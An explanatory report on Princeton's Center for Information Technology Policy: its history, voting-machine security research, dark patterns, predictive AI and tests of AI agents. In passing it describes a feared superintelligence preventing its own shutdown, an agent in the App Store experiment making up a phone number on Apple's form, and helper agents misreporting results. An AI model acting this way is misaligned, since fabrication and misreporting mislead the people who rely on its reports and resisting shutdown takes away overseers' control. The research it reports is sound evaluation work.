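# Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and its skepticism about AI claims

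## What is the Center for Information Technology Policy, and how did it come to study AI?

The Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) is a research center at Princeton University that studies how digital technologies affect society and how governments should respond to them. Princeton's engineering school and its School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA) run it. Its director is Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who first became known for his work on online privacy. The center's best-known work on AI is by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked there as a doctoral student in computer science. Together they wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025).

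The center's faculty hold posts in Princeton's departments, and visitors join them each year. The visitors announced for 2026–27 include Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher known for her work on privacy; Eamon Duede, a philosopher of science; and Shira Zilberstein, a sociologist who studies how researchers build and govern AI for healthcare. The group also includes several recent graduates, among them a former Google engineer and a former IBM data scientist.

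### Founding and directors

Princeton announced the center in December 2005, with the computer scientist Edward Felten as its first director. Felten said in the Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Center to address societal issues driven by technology* (2005) that the center was needed because officials were making decisions about technology they did not understand, while engineers often failed to think through the social effects of what they built. The center planned to study one problem at a time for 18 months, invite outside specialists, and finish with a report and a briefing in Washington. The list of possible topics included spam, spyware, medical privacy and electronic voting, but not AI.

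That gap had affected Felten himself. In 2000, a group of music and electronics companies offered a prize to anyone who could defeat the copy protection on their music files. As Shea recounts in *Brave new world*, a 2010 profile of the center, Felten's group did so, and the companies then invoked a copyright law against the group's planned paper on its method. Felten spent the following academic year at Stanford Law School studying such laws. Other Princeton professors were meanwhile holding irregular lunches on technology and society under the name "Group Without Acronym", and these interests led to a proposal for the center during the engineering school's planning in 2004, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Felten to lead new center for IT policy* (2005).

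Princeton's own pages date the center to 2005, but some reference works give 2007 without explaining why. The most likely reason is that the center had little staff of its own before then, though this is an inference. Princeton set aside time for fundraising after the announcement and scheduled the first project for the fall of 2006. According to *Steve Schultze to Join CITP as Associate Director*, on the center's blog, Freedom to Tinker, the first associate director, David Robinson, left in the summer of 2009 after two years, so he must have started in 2007.

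Felten led the center for thirteen years, apart from two periods in government. He was the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and antitrust agency, from January 2011 to August 2012. In 2015 he became a deputy chief technology officer at the White House, and the network-security specialist Nick Feamster served as acting director in his absence (Huber, 2015, *Felten Joins White House as Deputy Chief Technology Officer*). Felten returned in 2017. The sociologist Matthew Salganik later served as interim director and began a full term in July 2020 (CITP, 2020). Prateek Mittal, an engineer who works on privacy and security, filled in for a year from July 2022 while Narayanan was on sabbatical. Narayanan took over in July 2023 (Princeton Engineering, *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*).

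### Voting machines and shopping sites

Felten told Shea that Harvard's Berkman Center, then the best-known university center for technology policy, was "dominated by lawyers", and that Princeton had more engineers to offer. In practice, people at the center obtained a product already in use, worked out what it actually did, and took the result to officials.

Voting machines were the first big case. In 2006 Felten and two graduate students, Ariel Feldman and J. Alex Halderman, examined the Diebold AccuVote-TS, one of the most widely used voting machines in the United States. They wrote software that moved votes from one candidate to another and altered the machine's logs and counters to match. Anyone left alone with the machine or its memory card for about a minute could install it. The team also built a version that spread as a virus on the memory cards that election workers carry between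 machines, an attack that CITP's profile *Ed Felten* lists among his main results. The virus mattered most because an attacker might need to infect only one card to reach machines across a county.

Halderman became a professor at the University of Michigan, and in 2010 he studied the voting machines used throughout India, which Indian officials had called "infallible". Working with Hari Prasad, an engineer in Hyderabad, and several others, he built a "dishonest display board" from parts that anyone could buy. When fitted inside an unguarded machine, the board manipulated the vote totals. The experiment proved that the machines could misreport a count, but not that anyone had stolen an election. The attack also requires physical access, which good custody of the machines would make harder to get. Prasad reported that members of a local party had asked him to help steal an election. That August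 the police arrested him on a charge of stealing the machine the team had studied, which Halderman called "absolutely ridiculous". Halderman was a fellow of the center in the following academic year, so the Indian study is better described as work by someone in the center's circle, using its methods, than as part of its formal output.

These findings reached courts and legislatures. Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel served as an expert witness in a long lawsuit against New Jersey's paperless voting machines, and in October 2010 he helped persuade a state court to release the uncensored report on their flaws. According to Princeton Engineering's *Princeton center prepares a generation of leaders*, Halderman has testified before Congress on election security.

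The center's researchers could inspect a voting machine in a laboratory, but the web was so large that they had to automate the inspection. Journalists had reported on "dark patterns", web designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, but nobody knew how common they were. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur, Narayanan and five colleagues built a program that simulated a customer. It visited about 11,000 shopping sites and 53,000 product pages, put items in the cart, proceeded to checkout and recorded the text along the way. Software then grouped similar pieces of text so that the researchers could read the groups and label the manipulative ones by hand.

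They found 1,818 dark patterns, on about 11% of the sites. On 183 sites the messages were deceptive. Some "expiring" offers stayed unchanged after their countdown timers ran out, and some notices about other customers' purchases came from a random-number generator. The team also identified 22 outside companies that supplied such features ready-made. These figures are probably too low, since the program analyzed only text and would have missed tricks that relied on color or layout.

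In the fall of 2019, the center's new tech policy clinic, led by former New York state prosecutor Mihir Kshirsagar, brought FTC officials to Princeton to discuss how such research could help them protect consumers. Salganik said in an interview for Princeton SPIA's *CITP* (2020) that the officials also described problems they were seeing, which gave the researchers new things to study.

Some of the center's funding has come from industry, which raises the question of whether it influences the research. In 2010 the center was spending roughly $500,000 a year on staff, visitors and events, part of it seed money from Microsoft, and Nissenbaum's visiting post in 2026 carries Microsoft's name. Felten told Shea that the center's papers go through peer review and are judged on their arguments. That protects the quality of what the center publishes. It does less to address the worry that funding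 might affect which topics people choose, though Felten himself had been a leading government witness in the antitrust case against Microsoft.

### From software to automated decisions

The center's work on AI grew partly out of Felten's time in Washington. At the White House, he ran the Obama administration's initiative on AI and machine learning, which produced two public reports in the fall of 2016. In an interview for Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), he said the reports were motivated partly by industry's intense interest in AI and partly by public talk, from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among others, of a machine that might surpass people and escape their control. Felten concluded that AI was as transformative as many people said, on a level with the internet and mobile computing, and that most of its effects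 were still to come. Back at Princeton, he wanted to work on accountability and fairness when AI makes decisions about people.

That was the subject of "Accountable Algorithms", a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll, Felten and five others, including Robinson and Harlan Yu, both formerly of the center. Computers were by then helping to choose which taxpayers to audit and which travelers to search, and the people affected could not take these systems apart to examine them. The usual demand was for agencies to publish their source code, but the article argued that this is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Code is hard to interpret even for experts, and publishing it can expose private data or teach tax cheats how to avoid an audit. Publishing a program also doesn't prove that the agency used it in a given case.

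Their alternative uses cryptography. Before making any decisions, the agency publishes a "commitment", a string of characters computed from its decision rule. It reveals nothing about the rule, but it prevents the agency from later claiming to have committed to a different one. With each decision, the agency supplies a "zero-knowledge proof", a mathematical demonstration that the committed rule, applied to this person's data, gave this result. The person can check the proof without seeing the rule, and a court can order the agency to reveal the rule and compare it with the commitment. For random selections, such as the US visa lottery, the agency can also commit in advance to how it will draw its random numbers, so that no official can repeat the draw until a favored applicant wins.

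This guarantees only that the agency fixed one rule beforehand and applied it to everyone, which the article calls procedural regularity. If a program forecasts crime no better than a coin toss, the agency can still prove that it used the same program for everyone. The article also discusses ways to build fairness requirements into a system, but somebody has to check separately whether the forecasts are any good.

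Salganik and Narayanan took up that problem in a 2020 graduate seminar, "Limits to Prediction", where they questioned the belief that everything becomes predictable with enough data and the right algorithm. The seminar grew in part out of the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik helped organize and in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict how people's lives would turn out.

The center's present work on AI goes well beyond its two best-known authors. Posts on CITP's blog in 2025 covered, among other things:

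- a study by Jane Castleman and Aleksandra Korolova of "adultification" bias, the tendency to treat Black girls as older than their white peers, which they found even in models whose developers had trained them to avoid bias;
- work by Peter Henderson's group that treats the written principles governing AI models like statutes, with the ambiguities that judges know from the law;
- an argument by Boyi Wei that many safety tests of AI hacking tools understate the danger, because an attacker can go on improving the tool after the test.

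The clinic has also expanded its work with officials. In September 2025 it opened a State AI Policy Forum for state legislators and their staff. Kshirsagar (2025) wrote in *The State AI Policy Forum* that they otherwise hear mostly from industry lobbyists and from advocacy groups warning of dangers. In Washington, the center and SPIA hold roundtables for federal agencies and briefings for Congress. Princeton SPIA's *The Princeton AI Dialogues* lists events on AI companions and mental health in December 2025 and on jobs in April 2026.

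### What the skepticism is about

Narayanan and Kapoor are often contrasted with AI-risk advocates, who believe that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and want policy built around that danger. Much of the fear concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their aims line by line, and training can give a system aims that nobody intended. The result is misalignment, in which the system acts against the intent of its developer or user. People can correct or switch off a misaligned system if they notice the problem in time, but a superintelligence might anticipate this and prevent it, since almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that is still running. Many advocates also expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each generation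 of systems helps build a better one. That could leave people very little time to find and fix mistakes.

In a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan said, "We're not AI skeptics," and compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution, according to the transcript in his *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said his framework holds unless a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its earlier ones. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it".

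The skepticism is about particular claims, such as that rising scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with automatic scoring, mean AI is about to take people's jobs, or that a company will reach some milestone in the laboratory that suddenly puts everyone out of work. Narayanan doubts both claims but still expects AI to change most of working life. Researchers can test now how well benchmark scores predict performance in real work, much as they tested the voting machines, but no experiment available today can settle how a future system will affect employment. Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting those effects, and a good record in testing products lends their forecasts only limited support.

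Narayanan and Kapoor publish their forecasts under their own names, in essays and a newsletter, and colleagues at the center pursue research that does not depend on those forecasts. In the warning about hacking tools, for example, Wei criticizes tests that make AI look too safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed, along with Felten, to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI's risks, and Kapoor co-wrote its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. Princeton as a whole has no single position either. In September 2026 the university announced an AI Alignment and Safety initiative under the computer scientist Elad Hazan, who also directs Google DeepMind's Princeton laboratory. The initiative belongs to a new academic unit for AI and data science, according to Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support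 for AI and data science scholarship* (2026).

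## Which claims about AI have its researchers tested, and what did they find?

### *AI Snake Oil* and predictive AI

In November 2019 Narayanan gave a lecture at MIT called "How to recognize AI snake oil". Companies were then selling software that supposedly judged job applicants from a short video of them talking, and he compared such products to an elaborate random number generator. But he argued that programs that recognize faces or read medical scans had made real and rapid progress, and that programs that automate a judgment, such as spam filters, were imperfect but improving. He saw no such progress in programs that predict social outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime.

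Narayanan and Kapoor developed the lecture into a book, *AI Snake Oil*, published in September 2024. ChatGPT had appeared since the lecture, and the book separates generative AI, which produces text, images or code, from predictive AI, which forecasts events in a person's life, such as a crime or an illness, to guide decisions about that person. Narayanan and Kapoor considered generative AI a real advance, though unreliable and oversold. Their strongest claim was that predictive AI often cannot work as sold, however good the software becomes, because people's futures depend on events that no dataset contains.

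Much of what the book says about generative AI is out of date, because it describes chatbots and image generators from before AI agents could work on a software project for days. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor changed the name of their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil*, also the book's title, to that of their essay "AI as Normal Technology". The argument about predictive AI has dated less, since a better model cannot make up for information that nobody has collected.

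### How well can software predict a life?

The best evidence for that argument is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The challenge used data from a long-running study of more than 4,000 families with children born in large US cities around 2000. Research teams received nearly 13,000 variables about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organizers withheld.

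The organizers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best of the 160 teams with valid submissions scored about 0.2 on grades and on material hardship, and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. The best entries, with thousands of variables and modern machine learning, did only slightly better than a simple model the organizers had built with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and one measure from age nine closely related to the outcome.

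A few thousand families is a small dataset for machine learning, so models trained on more families might predict better. To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. Some of the error came from things the surveys had not asked about or from too few similar cases, which better data could partly fix, and some came from events after the data ended, which more data from the earlier period could not predict.

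Even a weak forecast can be useful to a lender with a million customers, which gains from being right slightly more often. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) asked in *Against Predictive Optimization* whether institutions should use such forecasts to make decisions about individuals. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and closely studied eight consequential systems, including COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They found the same problems in all eight. Developers often predict something easy to measure, such as arrests, instead of what matters, such as crimes. They train a model on one population and sell it for use on another. People also change their behavior once they know what the software rewards.

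Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. In the 1990s, researchers trained a model on the records of pneumonia patients, and it rated those with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients did die less often, but only because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

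The main objection to the case against predictive AI is that people make these decisions badly too. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York City bail records to simulate letting an algorithm choose whom to release. The algorithm could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants without more of those released skipping court. This is a serious challenge, because a tool only slightly better than chance may still outperform a judge. But that result depends on judges following the algorithm. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that when Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score, releases rose only a little and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Wang and colleagues put the burden on developers to show that a particular tool does more good than harm, so they don't rule out every tool.

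### Data leakage and the sepsis alarm

Many published studies report high accuracy despite the difficulty of prediction. One reason is data leakage, an error in which researchers train a model on information it would not have in real use, which inflates its measured accuracy. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan found 17 fields in which researchers had already reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. That count does not show how common the error is, because they looked for fields where someone had already found it.

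Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study was civil war prediction, where several political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a statistical method the field had used for decades. The pair reran the studies using the original code and data. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the whole dataset, including the test cases and whether war had broken out in them. The test data therefore contained information about the outcomes the models were supposed to predict. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected errors of this kind, the complex models did no better than logistic regression.

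Hundreds of US hospitals used a tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, that scored patients on their risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The tool was less accurate than advertised. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked it against about 38,500 hospital stays and found that it missed 67 of every 100 patients with sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

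It also raised many false alarms. About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. Over that many stays, the tool would sound 181 alarms, of which 22 would be correct, and would miss the other 44 cases. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, it gave the first a higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, and random guessing would give 50%.

One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which doctors often do because they already suspect sepsis. The 2021 figures describe the tool before Epic overhauled it in 2022. According to an October report that year by the health news site STAT, Epic changed the inputs and the definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients.

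Predicting sepsis may still be possible. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different system at five hospitals in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*. Patients died less often when staff confirmed the alarm within three hours. The study was not a randomized trial, so quicker staff may explain part of the difference. Still, an illness that has already begun is easier to predict than a child's grades six years ahead, because it leaves signs in the body.

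### Are AI agents becoming reliable?

The Princeton group has since moved most of its testing to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or code editor. In 2024 it released CORE-Bench, a benchmark that requires agents to reproduce the results of published studies using the studies' code and data. Kapoor declared the benchmark solved in December 2025. As scores like these rose, it became more urgent to examine aspects of performance that accuracy doesn't measure.

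Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their approach from aviation and nuclear engineering, where inspectors care about how a machine fails as well as how often. They posted the paper in February 2026 and have since extended it to newer models. They measure four things:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task;
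- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

To measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are, the researchers run each task five times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The formula deliberately penalizes mixed results heavily, because a user who cannot tell whether the next run will work has to check every one. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

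The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, the newest in mid-2026. It used two benchmarks, one with 165 research and office tasks and one that simulated an airline's customer service. Outside researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research and office tasks. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. The newest models broke fewer rules and estimated their own success more realistically.

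The gap between accuracy and reliability should close on any kind of task where accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent that nearly always succeeds is also consistent. The gap matters most at intermediate levels of accuracy. For example, an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten may be a good assistant but a poor choice to handle a customer's money unsupervised. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each. The team acknowledges in the revised paper that readers found a mistake in an earlier version's consistency calculation.

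Newer models are still inconsistent, according to Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026), which reports a November test of 12 models over 53,100 runs. Even the best agents in the test failed nearly four tasks in ten. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the Princeton study, came first. The two studies used different tasks, so their results do not show whether reliability has improved since the summer.

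### An iPhone app for $1,000

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. An agent may fail a task it could otherwise complete because a CAPTCHA blocks it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving agents a few long, messy tasks in real settings, letting people help with incidental obstacles, and reading the logs closely. The researchers started a project named CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run these "open-world evaluations."

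For the first, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They cared more about the paperwork than the programming. The paperwork included security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

The agent made two notable errors. It lost track of where the team had stored its login details and needed human help. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review form, which the team discovered only when they read the logs. People stepped in four other times because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and the rest went to checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check without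 being told to.

The app had flaws, including a sound switch that did nothing. One success shows that an agent can do the task, but not how often it would succeed. The researchers treated the result as an early warning and told Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps the same way.

In May 2026, Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied an existing system. The researchers still accepted the announcement as further evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck.

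### Can agents do AI research?

The most ambitious CRUX experiment examines whether AI could take over AI research, the idea behind recursive self-improvement. Most such tests give agents a number to improve, such as the speed of a training program. Much research has no such number, because someone must first decide which ideas are worth trying and what would count as an answer. Developers have also submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but they can submit many and report only the acceptances.

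In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, posted in July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues devised "shadow evaluations" to get around both problems. They found two research teams with written but unpublished papers and gave each paper's central question to an agent, which could not look up the answer. The teams then graded the agent's work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

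One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "personality" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data, such as medical or financial records, is losing accuracy because the incoming data has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web.

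The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. The human graders found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but still rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
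| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The logs show that the agent on the personality question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after only five. The other agent tried six approaches to the alarm and dropped all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It then argued that no alarm using the model's internal workings could beat simpler methods, a conclusion that the grader Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". AI reviewers of both agents' drafts raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded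 the conference's page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to get a better grade. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. The team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Nearly all of them wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

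People intervened three times during the main runs, to fix a software bug, to add 24 hours to the original five-day deadline, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The bug had repeatedly crashed the agents' sessions, and after each crash the agent had to resume from its project files and a short note about the error. To check whether the setup was to blame for the agents' failures, the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset to work with, an improvement on the first attempt, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and repeated most of the other failures.

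Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, had already answered the question in their own way, and had co-written the study. They graded no human-written paper under the same conditions, so the size of any bias is unknown, though it would have to be large to account for the gap between a 1 or a 2 and an acceptance. The agents had six days, while the human teams spent months, but the agents left time and money unused, so more might not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, and they released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that has since become public. Narayanan and Kapoor call the findings tentative in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* and say they want people who disagree with them on the core team next time.

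The models tested are now a bigger limitation. Stronger ones have replaced both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and even at the time the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its use for advanced AI research. Princeton University said CRUX planned to run a new experiment every one to two months, but on November 10, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described repeats of the research test with better models as planned. The same post announced STABL, a new non-profit that will take on this work.

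Until those repeats appear, the evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress on tasks that matter for AI research. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a test closer to the Princeton one, which gave five models 12 hours and powerful chips for each of 25 machine learning research problems and left them to design their own experiments. All five fell short of the target.

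## What does it mean to call AI a normal technology, and is it spreading as slowly as that implies?

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their forecast in the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They mean the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription to treat it as a tool that people can and should control. A normal technology in their sense can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did through the gradual work of people and institutions. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

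The easiest part of the "normal technology" view to test is its prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities grow quickly. They offer this as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and exclude military AI.

### From the laboratory to the economy

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a technical advance to its effects into four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Something different slows each stage. In slides with the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. Researchers invent large language models, and companies turn them into products such as AI code editors. Individuals then adopt the editors to make simple apps, and eventually society adapts to highly personalized software.

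Invention slows when researchers concentrate on popular ideas, as they did during the decades when most of the field neglected neural networks. Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Hardware and cost also hold back new methods. Narayanan and Kapoor put the least weight on the invention stage because they think their argument would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit.

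Innovation slows when developers can only improve a product through real-world use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data, but safety limited how fast each round could grow, and the process took over two decades. Booking travel is less dangerous, but mistakes are still too expensive for an AI agent to learn freely by trial and error. Much of what companies know is also only in employees' heads, so developers may have to repeat this learning process in each industry or even each firm.

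Adoption takes time because people have to learn what a product does well and change their habits. Diffusion takes longer still, because it can require new laws, new norms and changes in how firms are organized. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of predictive AI and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety, since simple models are easier to check.

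The main historical example in "AI as Normal Technology" is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. The example shows why a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity, but the delay could be shorter for AI because a company can change its software faster than it can rebuild a factory.

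The four stages also explain why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts based on benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could practice law. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and largely leaves out skills that are hard to grade. Preparing a court filing, for example, takes judgment, and good lawyers may disagree about the best strategy. The exam therefore has weak construct validity, meaning it does not measure what people take it to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think the only sure test is to build a product and try it with professionals. In 2025 they judged that such trials generally showed modest benefits, mostly from helping workers rather than replacing them, though copywriters and translators had already lost many jobs.

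### How much of the working day?

"AI as Normal Technology" cites a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

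Dividing either productivity figure by the matching share of hours gives 25%, which implies that people get that much more done in an hour with AI than without it. At that rate, AI would have to assist 20% of all working hours to raise productivity by 5%. If that took ten years, the gain would be about half a percentage point a year, which is valuable but gradual.

These figures are more than two years old, and the calculation fits chatbots better than agents. A person who spends ten minutes instructing an agent, which then does a day's work, has used AI for only ten minutes. The gain per assisted hour could therefore rise far above 25%, and a small share of hours could have a large effect. A current test of the thesis would need to measure how much finished work people get from AI, along with productivity and employment across the economy.

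### The dispute with the authors of *AI 2027*

Two weeks before the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project, a research group, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people at nearly everything. The group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that summer with Scott Alexander's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that their essay looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads.

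A doctor can open ChatGPT without the meetings, supplier payments and staff training that a hospital needed before it could use a sepsis tool. Alexander cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. He also argues that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other users. AI companies face little regulation and know their own products well, so the usual barriers hardly slow them.

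He is equally doubtful about the limits on learning from the real world. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may only show that today's AI learns inefficiently from its data. Future systems might need far fewer examples. If so, better AI research could remove part of a barrier that Narayanan and Kapoor consider external to the technology.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey,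 about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. That is far below Alexander's 76%, but "clinical decisions" covers much more than second opinions, and neither figure measures how often doctors used AI or how much they relied on it.

The figure for thinking models can support either side. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that products matter as well as models, which seems right. But it also means that one software update removed a barrier that had lasted almost a year. Other barriers, such as licensing laws and hospital procedures, probably cannot be removed that quickly.

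By November 2025 the two sides had found more agreement than they expected. Their joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that it would not be normal if that happened within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could build such a system in the laboratory. They think it would have to learn from long experience in the world, which would limit the pace of development. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

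### The evidence of late 2026

A year later, the evidence on capability is much stronger. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the joint statement, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's system works under human direction, so it does not contradict that expectation, though the company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system is weaker evidence about diffusion. A well-defined research task resembles chess more than driving, since a failed attempt harms nobody and the company can try again.

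The non-profit METR tracks AI capability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Kinniment and colleagues at METR found in November that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software work. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025.

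The results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the Princeton group's shadow evaluations, in which agents handled the engineering but not the open-ended research. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him.

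METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. OpenAI's internal figures give some idea of how much this matters. In a November follow-up to its *Research acceleration* report, the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

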